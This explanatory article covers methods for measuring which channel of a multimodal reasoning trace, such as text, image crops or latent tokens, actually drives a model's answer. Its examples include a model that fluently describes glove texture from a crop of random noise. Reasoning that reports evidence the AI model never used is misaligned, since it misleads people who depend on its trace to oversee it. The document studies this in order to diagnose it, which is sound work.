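# How to Measure Which Channel of a Multi-Channel Reasoning Trace Drives the Answer

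## What a multi-channel reasoning trace is and how a channel can be idle

A reasoning trace is everything an AI model reads and produces between receiving a question and giving its final answer. The trace is multi-channel if it mixes words with images, tool results or other non-verbal content, and each kind of content is a channel. A channel can be idle, meaning it has no influence on the answer, even if it takes up much of the trace and looks essential. Researchers have therefore developed experiments that measure what each channel contributes.

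A short example shows most of the parts of a multi-channel trace. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave several models a photograph and asked whether a glove in it was rubber, cotton, kevlar or leather. One model, DeepEyes, first wrote a thought saying that the glove looked flexible, that people often wear rubber gloves to handle food, and that a closer look would confirm the material. It then issued a crop-and-zoom call, which requests an enlarged region of the photograph. Wang and colleagues replaced the crop with an image of random coloured pixels. In a second thought, the model still described the glove as blue, smooth and pliable, like rubber gloves for handling food, and it answered "rubber".

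### The channels

The glove trace has four channels: the text of the question, the input image, the written chain of thought (also called the scratchpad) and the requested crop. Other systems add more. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fitting a new sofa into a cluttered room. A model can call a program that measures the free space, write code that draws a floor plan, or generate a picture of the rearranged room and check whether the sofa blocks a path. Some models also feed vectors (lists of numbers) back to themselves as intermediate visual steps, without producing a viewable picture.

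| Channel | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Question text | The question and any answer options | User |
| Input image | The picture that the question is about | User |
| Written chain of thought | Reasoning in words | Model |
| Requested crop | An enlarged region of the input image | Cropping program, at the model's request |
| Tool result | Output of code, a measurement, text read from an image | Outside program, at the model's request |
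| Generated image | A new picture made during reasoning | Model |
| Latent visual token | A vector that people cannot read | Model |

A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, processes text and images as a single sequence. A visual encoder divides the image into a grid of small patches and computes vectors that describe them. Another component, often a small one called a projector, converts those vectors into the form the language model takes as input. Text enters as tokens (whole words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. The language model processes the whole sequence, generates the next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

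*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name that adds image crops to the sequence as it reasons. The model writes a call that contains the name of the zoom tool, four numbers marking the corners of a box and, optionally, a label for the object inside. A program cuts out the region, and the resulting image tokens go onto the end of the sequence. Generation then resumes, with text and image tokens alternating until the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of crops. Every later token can draw on every earlier one, but nothing in this design forces it to, so the answer can depend entirely on the original photograph and the question even when the sequence contains a crop.

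### What "epiphenomenal" means

Such a channel is called epiphenomenal, a term from the philosophy of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no physical effects. In 1874 Thomas Huxley, who held this view, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the locomotive's work. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) apply the term to written reasoning that continues after the answer has settled and leaves the answer's probability essentially unchanged. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a similar term, "decorative-thinking step", for a step with minimal causal impact on the model's prediction.

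A whole channel is epiphenomenal, or idle, if the model produces it or takes it as input but its content has no effect on the answer. This means that replacing the channel's content with different content, while treating the rest of the trace in some specified way, leaves the answer unchanged.

Whether a channel is idle depends on the model, the questions, the replacement content, and whether the later parts of the trace stay fixed or the model writes them afresh. For example, a crop that is idle for a question about a large red bus may be indispensable for one about a distant number plate. The definition also concerns only the answer, so an idle crop can still change the wording of the next thought, prompt another call or use computing time.

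### Finding out by intervention

Observation alone cannot show that a channel affects the answer, because both may have the same cause. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it, since low air pressure produces both. Similarly, the model's first pass over the photograph may lead both to a zoom call on the glove and to the answer "rubber". Sensible crops and correct answers could then occur together across thousands of questions even if no crop ever influenced an answer.

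An intervention breaks that link. The experimenter sets the barometer's needle by hand and watches whether the weather changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the ideal intervention as a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the thing changed. The needle's setting must also be independent of the common cause, air pressure. If the experimenter reads the pressure first and sets the needle to match, the needle and the storm will still go together.

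For a reasoning trace, the experimenter sets a channel's content by hand, which the causal literature writes as do(X = x). *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of visual search in crowded scenes, includes a simple version. It replaces every crop with a black image of the same dimensions, while the model still chooses when and where to crop. If accuracy falls, the model was using something in the real crops. Some models do use them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower with randomly chosen crops than with the crops they had requested.

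Two other runs on the glove question show why the answer and the trace should be examined separately. Mini-o3 received a crop from the wrong part of the photograph, wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, and requested another region. Qwen3-VL-8B received a black image, apologised for a technical issue and answered "rubber" from the original photograph. It acknowledged the missing crop in its trace but still had enough information elsewhere to answer. The two models received different replacement images, so these runs can't be used to rank them.

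### Three cases that look alike

When an experimenter replaces a channel's content and the answer stays the same, there are three possible explanations.

*Only the call's presence matters.* A zoom call might raise the model's confidence in a guess it has already written down, whatever cropped image comes back. Wang and colleagues show this possibility in their causal diagram as an arrow from the call to the answer that bypasses the crop. In this case the crop's content is idle, but removing the call and the crop together would change the answer.

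*A channel can be idle because another channel already supplies its content.* *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows two models' runs on a question about a motorcycle helmet. One model received the crop it had requested and wrote that the rider's helmet was clearly white. The other, trained without returned images, requested nearly the same crop, received a line of text saying that the image output had been skipped, and also answered "white". Both models still had the original photograph, and the second model's call had already singled out the rider at the lower left. The paper calls the returned image a "redundant carrier". The example illustrates the idea but proves little, because it compares two separately trained models on one question. A redundant crop could still determine the answer if the original photograph were too blurred to use.

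Redundancy also varies with the task. *ThinkMorph* (2025) compares reasoning in text alone with reasoning that interleaves text and images. It reports that text is enough for a set of chart questions, but that interleaving does better on a test of fine visual detail.

*Neither the content nor the presence matters.* The experimenter can delete the channel and the answer stays the same, even when no other channel carries the same information. Written rechecking late in a trace may be an example, since Scalena and colleagues could cut the reasoning short once the answer had settled and still obtain it. This result alone does not rule out redundancy, because the late steps may repeat the earlier ones.

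Replacing the content gives the same result in all three cases. Other interventions separate them:

| Explanation | Replace the content | Remove the channel | Replace the content after disabling other sources of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the presence matters | No change | Answer changes | No change |
| Another channel supplies the content | No change | No change | Answer changes |
| Neither matters | No change | No change | No change |

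The table is idealised, since a real channel can be partly redundant and also have a presence effect. An engineer who wants a cheaper system can still use the distinction when deciding which channels to delete. Deleting a channel that does nothing is harmless, but deleting a redundant one removes a backup, and deleting one that works by its presence changes accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content.

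### Why good-looking steps and good scores are weak evidence

The crop in DeepEyes's glove run was noise, yet the second thought, which directly follows it, mentions colour and texture as if reporting what the zoom revealed. That description must have come from somewhere else, most likely the original photograph and the model's first thought, which had already proposed rubber. A model would write a fluent description after an image whether it had used the image or had already settled on the answer.

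*See2Think* (2026) separates three questions about a visual step: whether the action is relevant to the task, whether the returned image accurately shows the result of that action, and whether later reasoning depends on that image. A crop centred exactly on the glove satisfies the first two conditions, but later reasoning may still not depend on it.

Benchmark scores have a different weakness because training changes more than one thing at a time. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Training with crops raised accuracy on V*, a benchmark of small objects in large photographs, from 71.2 to 90.1 percent. A version trained on the same data to reason in text only reached 88.5 percent, so 17.3 of the 18.9 points were available without any cropping. Training with crops clearly helped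 on HR-Bench 8K, a benchmark with even larger images, where the version with crops scored 72.6 percent and the text-only version 60.8. Even so, comparing two separately trained models cannot establish which crops, in which runs, changed an answer.

### Earlier models that ignored an input

Models neglected some of their inputs before reasoning traces existed. The best-known early cases come from visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. Goyal and colleagues (2017) drew attention to models that did well on this task by relying on patterns in the wording. If nearly every banana in the training questions is yellow, a model can learn to answer "yellow" from the word "banana" without using the picture. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives the right answers in training without using the evidence the task's designers intended.

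A related problem is modality imbalance, in which a model learns from one type of input at the expense of another. In *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (2023), Wei, Feng and colleagues studied this problem in models that recognise human actions from video and sound. They credited each input with what it contributed to a correct prediction, averaged over every order of adding the inputs. Across whole datasets, one input tended to dominate the other. The balance also varied between clips. For example, a motorcycle is hard to see in one clip, but its wheel is clearly visible in another. As an input contributes less, the full model performs more like a model that never had that input.

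Current vision-language models still show some of this. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, attribute it partly to the strength of the language models inside them. They report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 35 percent of four-option questions correctly with a blank white image, against 48 percent with the real one. But in *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), answers followed the image 2.3 to 6.1 times as often as they followed the model's prior expectation.

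### What changes when images arrive during reasoning

In those earlier systems, the encoder processed the picture once, before the model wrote anything, and all the reasoning that followed was text. Su and colleagues call this thinking *about* images. In thinking *with* images, each step can be a piece of text or a new visual item, and it depends on the steps before it.

Replacing a crop is more complicated than replacing an input image, which comes from outside, so changing it disturbs nothing earlier in the trace. A crop's position depends on what the model has already written, and its content can affect every later thought and call, so a single replacement may change the rest of the trace. Su and colleagues describe how a wrong crop can mislead a model even without an experimenter's intervention. A model trying to identify a product's material zooms in on the wooden table beneath it by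 mistake, then produces a coherent analysis of wood grain and varnish.

Crops also have built-in redundancy, because each one repeats part of a picture the model already has. A crop can add detail that the first encoding of a large photograph lost, which matters most when the object is small or blurred. The request for a crop also provides information, because its coordinates and label specify where to look and what to look for before the model receives the crop. An experiment that removes both the request and the crop therefore cannot separate the influence of the words from that of the image.

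Latent visual tokens are also difficult to assess because the written part of the trace may not show what they contribute. The model in *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) reinserts selected image features into its reasoning as vectors. Replacing those vectors changed task outcomes and could change which features the model selected later, even when the words in between stayed the same.

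## Deciding which effect to measure

Replacing a crop can change the answer directly or through later thoughts and zoom calls. Which of these effects to count depends on the purpose of the experiment. The phrase "causal weight" is ambiguous because it can refer to at least five quantities: the average treatment effect, the controlled direct effect, the natural indirect effect, necessity, and sufficiency. The same crop can score high on one and zero on another.

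### The causal graph of a tool call

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first can change the second. Wang and colleagues draw one for a crop-and-zoom call with four items: the question with its image, the tool action (the model's request), the returned observation (the crop) and the answer.

Three paths lead from the question and image to the answer:

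- *Directly.* The model answers from the original photograph, as it would without a tool.
- *Through the observation.* The question prompts a request, the request returns a crop, and what the crop shows changes the answer.
- *Straight from the action.* The question prompts a request, and the request changes the answer whatever the crop shows.

Wang and colleagues regard the direct path from the action as an undesired shortcut, but a request that points the later reasoning to the right object may be useful in itself.

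A trace with several calls repeats this graph and adds arrows from each observation to every later action.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the formulas below, Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Y(x) is the value of Y when the experimenter sets X, some part of the trace, to x, and x₀ is the comparison setting. E is the average over questions, and over repeated runs if the model's output is random.

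The average treatment effect, which Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls the total effect, is the whole change in accuracy from switching X, by whatever path:

ATE = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x₀)]

If x means that the model may use the zoom tool and x₀ means that it must answer without it, this is the accuracy gained from the tool. An engineer needs this number to decide whether the tool is worth the extra computation. A gain doesn't show that the model used its crops, because the number combines the path through the observation with the path directly from the action to the answer.

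A controlled direct effect is the change in accuracy from switching X while the experimenter holds some later item, Z, at a chosen value z:

CDE(z) = E[Y(x, z)] − E[Y(x₀, z)]

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this contrast to Robins's 1986 work on successive medical treatments, in which he asked whether the first treatment would still matter if everyone received the second. For a zoom call, an experimenter could return the same grey square whether the zoom targets the glove or the table beneath it. Any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the request itself.

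In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) use two measures that amount to controlled direct effects. For the Visual Effect, they replace the crops in a trace with crops from the wrong locations and keep the written reasoning fixed. For the Textual Effect, they have another model, GPT-4o, insert mistakes into the written reasoning and keep the crops fixed. They describe the measures as a diagnostic probe and do not claim strict causal identification.

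Holding the text fixed can make the Visual Effect small even when the answer depends on the crop. Suppose a crop shows a number plate and the model copies the number into its next thought. If the experimenter then replaces the crop but keeps the thought, the answer will probably stay the same, even though the number came only from the crop. A small Visual Effect therefore means that the crop adds little beyond what is already in the text. To measure the crop's total effect, the experimenter has to let the model rewrite everything that follows the replacement.

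The natural indirect effect isolates the influence that passes through an intermediate item, or mediator. X stays at its comparison setting, while the mediator Z takes the value it would have had under x:

NIE = E[Y(x₀, Z(x))] − E[Y(x₀)]

Suppose x₀ is a request for the table and x is a request for the glove. The experimenter leaves the request for the table in the trace but returns the crop of the glove. If accuracy rises, the improvement came through the crop. Wang and colleagues estimate this kind of effect with Visual Evidence Gain, which keeps the model's actual request and compares the real crop with one from elsewhere in the photograph.

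The natural direct effect does the reverse, switching X while the mediator keeps the value it had under x₀:

NDE = E[Y(x, Z(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

Pearl explains that natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because the experimenter would have to observe the same patients both with and without treatment. This is much easier with models, because an experimenter can save a trace up to the zoom call and run the model from that point as often as necessary. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, likewise notes that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers control the whole computation.

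Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only when taken with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the drug's total effect is a full recovery, but its natural direct and indirect effects are both zero. The direct effect is zero because it is measured with aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, and the drug does not work without aspirin. The indirect effect is zero because aspirin does not work without the drug. The controlled direct effect is zero if the experimenter withholds aspirin and a full recovery if everyone takes it.

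Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x back to x₀. In linear systems, this makes the total effect the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but language models are not linear. A crop that helps only after the request has specified what to look for would behave like the aspirin, and a report giving only the two natural effects would not show its benefit.

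### Necessity and sufficiency

An average effect does not directly tell a reader how many correct answers needed the crop. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two quantities for questions like this:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a correct answer produced with the crop would have been wrong without it.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a wrong answer produced without the crop would have been correct with it.

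Write p₁ for accuracy with the crop and p₀ for accuracy without it. Under two assumptions, the formulas are simple:

PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The first assumption is that nothing affects both whether the crop is present and what the answer is, which holds if the experimenter randomly chooses which runs include the crop. The second, monotonicity, is that adding the crop never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

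For example, if a crop raises accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, PN is 30/90, or about 33 percent, and PS is 30/40, or 75 percent. Most of the correct answers did not need the crop, but the crop corrects three quarters of the answers that are wrong without it. Both descriptions are accurate, but each alone would give a different impression.

Monotonicity is doubtful for crops because a badly placed crop can mislead a model. Without that assumption, Tian and Pearl's bounds in this example allow any PN from 33 to 44 percent and PS from 75 to 100 percent. If the model's output is deterministic, the experimenter can avoid the problem by running every question both ways and counting the answers that change.

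"Sufficiency" also has another meaning in this literature. Liu and colleagues call crops sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crops alone. This tests what information the crops contain, so crops can pass and still have no effect on the answer of the model that requested them.

### Two channels worked in full

An invented example shows how these measures can disagree. A model answers four-option questions about gloves, using a piece of text, T, and a crop, V. With neither, it guesses and gets 25 percent right. Consider three cases:

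- *Redundant.* The text names the glove's material, and the crop shows it clearly.
- *Synergy.* The crop shows four gloves of different materials, and the text specifies which glove the question is about.
- *Text-only.* The text names the material, and the crop shows a bare table.

| Case | Neither | T alone | V alone | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Redundant | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Synergy | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
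| Text-only | 25 | 100 | 25 | 100 |

The simplest measure is the single-removal effect, which is the accuracy with both channels minus the accuracy after removing one. In the redundant case, removing the text leaves the crop, so the effect is 100 − 100 = 0, and removing the crop also gives 0. In the synergy case, removing either channel lowers accuracy by 100 − 25 = 75 points. In the text-only case, removing the text lowers accuracy by 75 points, and removing the crop doesn't change it.

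The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It averages what a channel adds over every order in which the channels could arrive. With two channels there are only two orders, so for the text:

Shapley(T) = ½ × (T alone − neither) + ½ × (both − V alone)

In the redundant case this is ½ × 75 + ½ × 0 = 37.5 points, and in the synergy case it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 75 = 37.5 points. The crop also gets 37.5 points in both cases. In the text-only case, the text gets 75 and the crop gets 0.

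The interaction term compares the joint contribution of the two channels with the sum of their separate contributions:

Interaction = both − T alone − V alone + neither

This gives 100 − 100 − 100 + 25 = −75 in the redundant case, 100 − 25 − 25 + 25 = +75 in the synergy case, and 100 − 100 − 25 + 25 = 0 in the text-only case.

| Case | Remove T | Remove V | Shapley T | Shapley V | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
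| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | −75 |
| Synergy | 75 | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 | +75 |
| Text-only | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

Removing one channel at a time makes both redundant channels seem to have no effect, but removing both would reduce accuracy from 100 to 25 percent. Removing only the crop also can't distinguish the redundant case from the text-only case.

Shapley values fail differently, since they can't distinguish redundancy from synergy. This matters because an engineer can drop either of two redundant channels without hurting accuracy, but dropping either of two synergistic channels reduces the model to guessing.

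The sign of the interaction term separates redundancy from synergy, but the term is not enough alone because it is also zero for a model that ignores both channels. The table of four accuracies distinguishes all of these cases, and every other measure here can be calculated from it. For instance, the effect of removing a channel is its Shapley value plus half the interaction term, and the effect of adding it alone is that value minus half the interaction term.

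A channel's necessity and sufficiency also depend on whether the other channel is present. In the redundant case, the crop's PN is 0 when the text is present. Without the text, PN rises to 75 percent and PS to 100 percent. In the synergy case, the crop reaches these values only when the text is present. PN is 75 percent rather than 100 because the model would have guessed a quarter of the answers correctly anyway.

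Averaging over a benchmark can hide both patterns. If half the questions are redundant and half synergistic, the four accuracies are 25, 62.5, 62.5 and 100 percent. The interaction term is then zero, as if the channels made separate contributions that added up. The experimenter should therefore fill in the table for each question before averaging, with repeated runs where the output is random.

The table is more informative with a third setting for the crop, in which a crop is present but taken from the wrong place. As long as the wrong crop does not mislead the model, the change from no crop to a wrong crop is the presence effect, and the change from a wrong crop to the right one is the content effect. If each channel is either present or absent, the number of combinations to test doubles with every added channel, so four channels need 16 and seven need 128.

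### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers call the redundant case overdetermination, which means that an outcome has several causes, each sufficient on its own. It is a problem for the "but-for" test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Removing a single channel from a trace applies the same test.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate the difficulty with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one scenario, which corresponds to the redundant case, either match alone would burn the forest down. In the other, which corresponds to the synergy case, it takes both. If either match is enough, neither passes the but-for test, so the test identifies no individual cause of the fire.

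Halpern and Pearl address this by testing each factor under a contingency, a hypothetical change to something else. If the other match had not been lit, the fire would have depended on this one, so this match counts as a cause. Further conditions rule out contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. Under this definition, each match is a cause in both scenarios, so the definition, like the Shapley value, doesn't distinguish between them.

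*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) removes the blind spot by letting an experimenter hold other factors fixed only at the values they actually had. Under this rule, if either of two matches is enough to start a fire, preventing the fire requires changing both, so the matches together are the cause and each is only part of it. If the fire needs both matches, each one is a cause by itself.

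Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns contingency into a graded measure. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. A voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In the glove example, each channel has responsibility 1/2 in the redundant case and 1 in the synergy case. The measure therefore distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't show how many points of accuracy depend on the channels.

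Pre-emption is harder to detect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as a structure in which either of two routes might have produced the outcome, but only one operates. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Dyrkolbotn remarks that the exact meanings of pre-emption and overdetermination tend to be elusive, and offers definitions that don't presuppose any one theory of causation.

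The same thing can happen in a trace if the model settles on "rubber" in its first thought, before a crop arrives that would have led it to the same answer. The four accuracies are then 25, 100, 100 and 100 percent, as if both channels had acted together, so a reader cannot distinguish pre-emption from overdetermination using the table.

Halpern and Pearl explain that the analysis also needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate produced the outcome. In the bottle example, this variable is whether each rock hit. For a trace, a natural choice is the answer the model favours just before the crop arrives. An experimenter can stop the model there and read the probability of each option. If "rubber" is already nearly certain, the text produced the answer before the crop arrived. The accuracy with the crop alone then shows whether the crop could have produced the answer without the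 text.

Mueller describes both structures inside neural networks, where researchers often disable one component at a time. Some components take over only after another has been disabled, which is a form of pre-emption. Mueller recommends intervening on combinations of components, and inserting a component's signal where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Inserting one channel alone fills in the cells of the table that removing one channel at a time leaves empty.

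Mueller also acknowledges that, as of 2024, no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination by components of a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions often add up, and each one remains detectable. Whole channels that overlap, such as a crop and the original image, seem more likely to overdetermine the answer.

Mueller also warns about chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a wrong crop may prompt a second request that leads to the correct answer, even though a good first crop would have led to the same answer. So even if a crop changed the next thought, and editing that thought changes the answer, the crop may not have changed the answer.

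### Partial information decomposition

Information theory offers another way to separate redundancy from synergy. Partial information decomposition splits everything that two sources reveal about a result into four parts: information that both sources carry, information unique to each one, and information available only from the combination. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, apply it to models that combine text and images. In their notation:

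I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The left side is the total information about the result Y, R is the redundant part, U₁ and U₂ are the unique parts, and S is the synergistic part.

Simple examples with ones and zeros match the three glove cases. If both inputs are identical and the output copies them, all the information is redundant. If the output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ (XOR), neither input alone helps predict the output, and all the information is synergistic. If the output copies the first input and the second is unrelated to it, all the information is unique to the first.

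Amit and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy after removing an input cannot show whether the input was informative by itself or only in combination with others. They also criticize MM-SHAP for adding up the absolute Shapley contributions of each input, which discards their direction and interaction. But their own summary score has a similar weakness, because it divides each input's unique information by the total unique information and leaves out R and S. In the pure redundancy and XOR examples, both unique parts are zero, so the score is 0/0 and cannot make the distinction that motivated the method.

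The decomposition also measures association. Amit and colleagues compute it from a model's internal vectors in ordinary runs, without intervening, so it cannot rule out a common cause. Setting each channel's content independently at random would rule one out, but it would also destroy the agreement between channels that made them redundant in ordinary use. The decomposition is better suited to finding candidates for redundancy and synergy than to proving that a channel had an effect.

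### Whether one number can be enough

All this supports the general objection that no single number can be "the" weight of a channel. The glove example seems decisive against any score that gives each channel one number and makes the numbers add up to the total gain. The gain is 75 points in both the redundant and synergy cases, and the channels play symmetrical roles, so a fair division must give each channel 37.5 in both cases and cannot distinguish them. A better formula for dividing the gain would not help, because the problem is the requirement to divide it.

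A developer comparing hundreds of training runs still needs a single number to rank them by, and a Shapley value is a sensible way to divide up a total for accounting. Philosophical definitions of causation do not settle which measure is correct either. Halpern concedes that no definition of causation can be convincingly proved right, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful. Halpern and Pearl also make every judgment about causation depend on a particular causal model, including the choice of variables.

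The objection therefore rules out an unqualified weight, but a single number is informative if the report states what it compares. Readers need to know what the replacement content was, how the rest of the trace was treated, and what counted as a change. Liu and colleagues, for example, compare average accuracy before and after an intervention. If an intervention changed ten answers in a hundred from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right, average accuracy would stay the same even though twenty answers had changed.

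Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of channels grows. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds every actual cause of an event, and demonstrates it on causal graphs of up to 15 items. The algorithm needs the equations linking those items, which nobody has for a reasoning trace. For larger sets of components, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a combination step by step instead of trying them all. A reasonable compromise for traces is to run the full four-cell table only on the pairs of channels most likely to overlap, such as a crop and the original image.

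### Choosing an effect for a purpose

| Purpose | Effect to measure | Comparison to run |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a tool is worth its cost | Average treatment effect | Tool available against tool unavailable |
| Learn whether the model uses what a crop shows | Natural indirect effect through the crop | Same request, with the real crop against a different one |
| Learn whether the request itself moves the answer | Controlled direct effect of the request | Different requests, with the same crop returned |
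| Delete one channel and keep the rest | Single-removal effect, or necessity | All channels against all but one |
| Find out whether a channel could serve as a backup | Sufficiency with the other sources disabled | That channel alone against none |
| Tell redundancy from synergy | Interaction term, with all four accuracies | Neither channel, each alone, and both |
| Share a total gain among channels | Shapley values, with the interaction term | Every combination of channels |
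| Explain one particular answer | Actual causation | Remove channels singly and together, and read the favoured answer before each one arrives |

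## Choosing what to put in a channel's place

Each of these effects compares a channel's real content with an alternative, and the choice of alternative can greatly change the result. On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 91.1 percent of questions correctly with the crops it requested. When Wang and colleagues replaced every crop, accuracy fell to 61.8 percent with plain black images, 30.4 percent with crops from random places in the same photograph, and 28.8 percent with random coloured pixels. The crops therefore seem to add between 29 and 62 points, depending on the replacement.

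### Replacements that empty the channel

*Deletion* removes both a channel's content and its presence. It also shortens the trace, which gives the model fewer steps of computation before it answers, and it can break a format that the model learned in training. For example, models that use latent visual tokens usually place a marker before and after them. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these markers separately from the vectors between them. Replacing the vectors barely changed accuracy, but corrupting the markers could make the output degenerate. An experimenter who deleted the markers and vectors together might wrongly attribute the damage to the missing vectors.

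*A blank image* removes the detail but keeps the channel's place and dimensions. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that seven models fell to near chance when they received no image, but most stayed well above chance when the researchers blacked out the image to varying degrees or mixed it with noise. Partial blackening leaves some of the picture visible, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an image present. A model can also treat a blank image as a fault and return to the original photograph, as Qwen3-VL-8B did in the glove run. This probably explains why black images hurt it least.

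*Noise* also removes the detail, but it adds a busy pattern unlike any photograph. When the channel consists of vectors, the experimenter can make the noise more like the original vectors. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), for example, draws random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the originals.

The obvious way to blank out a vector is to replace it with zeros, but a vector of zeros is still an input, and possibly one that never appeared in training. An average is a milder replacement. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) replaces the vectors for one object in a picture with the mean of all the picture's vectors, then repeats the test with zeros as a check. The mean may also be unlike anything in training, since an average of many real vectors need not resemble any of them.

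### Replacements that supply different content

*Content from an unrelated example* looks normal on its own but does not fit the question. It also allows a more specific test than measuring the drop in accuracy. Guo and colleagues inserted latent tokens from one question's run into another's, and the model switched to the first question's answer in 5.3 to 12.7 percent of cases, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. If the tokens had carried an answer the model could use, the rate should have been well above chance.

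The same approach works for text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces a navigation model's written reasoning with a fixed passage from the model's own outputs. The passage concludes that the model should turn right. The wording is familiar to the model, but the passage may contradict the scene.

*A same-shape crop from elsewhere in the image* keeps the size, lighting and style of a real crop. But it doesn't match the request, and a model may detect the mismatch. The crop may also show another object that points to a wrong answer.

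*Editing a sentence* can leave almost everything else in the channel unchanged. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, for example, adds small random amounts to the numbers in a reasoning step. However, the edited step then no longer matches the question or earlier steps, so a model that checks its work can find and fix the error.

*A resampled step* is one the model writes itself. The experimenter cuts the trace just before the original step and has the model continue, repeating this until it produces a step with a different meaning. The new step fits its context, but the removed idea may return later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps resampling until the idea no longer returns, and calls the number of interventions this takes the idea's "resilience".

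### Lower accuracy and unchanged accuracy

Accuracy can fall because the model needed the missing information or because the replacement disrupted its processing. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves et al., 2026) reports that one version of the latent-token model Monet fell from 76 to 41 percent accuracy when zeros replaced its latent tokens, but scored 78 percent when the tokens were skipped entirely. Since the model did just as well without the tokens, the 35-point drop came from the disruption caused by the zeros, not from losing the tokens' content.

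*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push a model's internal states outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect behaviour. Others activate normally dormant pathways, and the resulting change in behaviour reveals little about how the model ordinarily works.

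Unchanged accuracy is easier to interpret. Viveiros and colleagues tried four replacements on four latent-token models: zeros, noise, tokens made from an unrelated image, and no tokens. On both of their main benchmarks, every model had at least one replacement that kept accuracy within two points of the original. They argue that one such replacement is enough to show that the model can reach that score without the information in the original tokens, because the replacement contains no information about the answer. The other replacements may lower accuracy, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because disruption can explain the drop.

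The argument depends on the replacement being uninformative. A random crop might include the right object, so Liu and colleagues accept only crops that barely overlap the original. The best of four noisy scores may also match the original score by chance. And the model may have used a channel it didn't need, if a redundant channel made up for its loss.

### Fixed transcripts and live runs

The experimenter also has to decide what happens after the replacement. A finished trace can be replayed with different crops, leaving everything the model wrote unchanged. Wang and colleagues rejected this design because the later thoughts would leak what the real crops showed. Replaying only the coordinates of each crop avoids the leak, but it stops the model from choosing new regions in response to what it sees.

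The same leak could shrink Liu and colleagues' Visual Effect. But Wang and colleagues found almost no effect for DeepEyes even without the leak. DeepEyes scored 83.3 percent on V* with real crops and 83.8 percent with random ones.

The test was live: the model received the replacements as it reasoned and wrote everything afterwards itself. A live test captures the total effect, including changes in the model's later steps. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 1.1 calls per question with real crops and 6.5 with random crops. With random crops, 59.2 percent of its runs reached the limit of 12 calls, and Mini-o3 reached its limit even more often. A run that reached the limit without answering counted as wrong.

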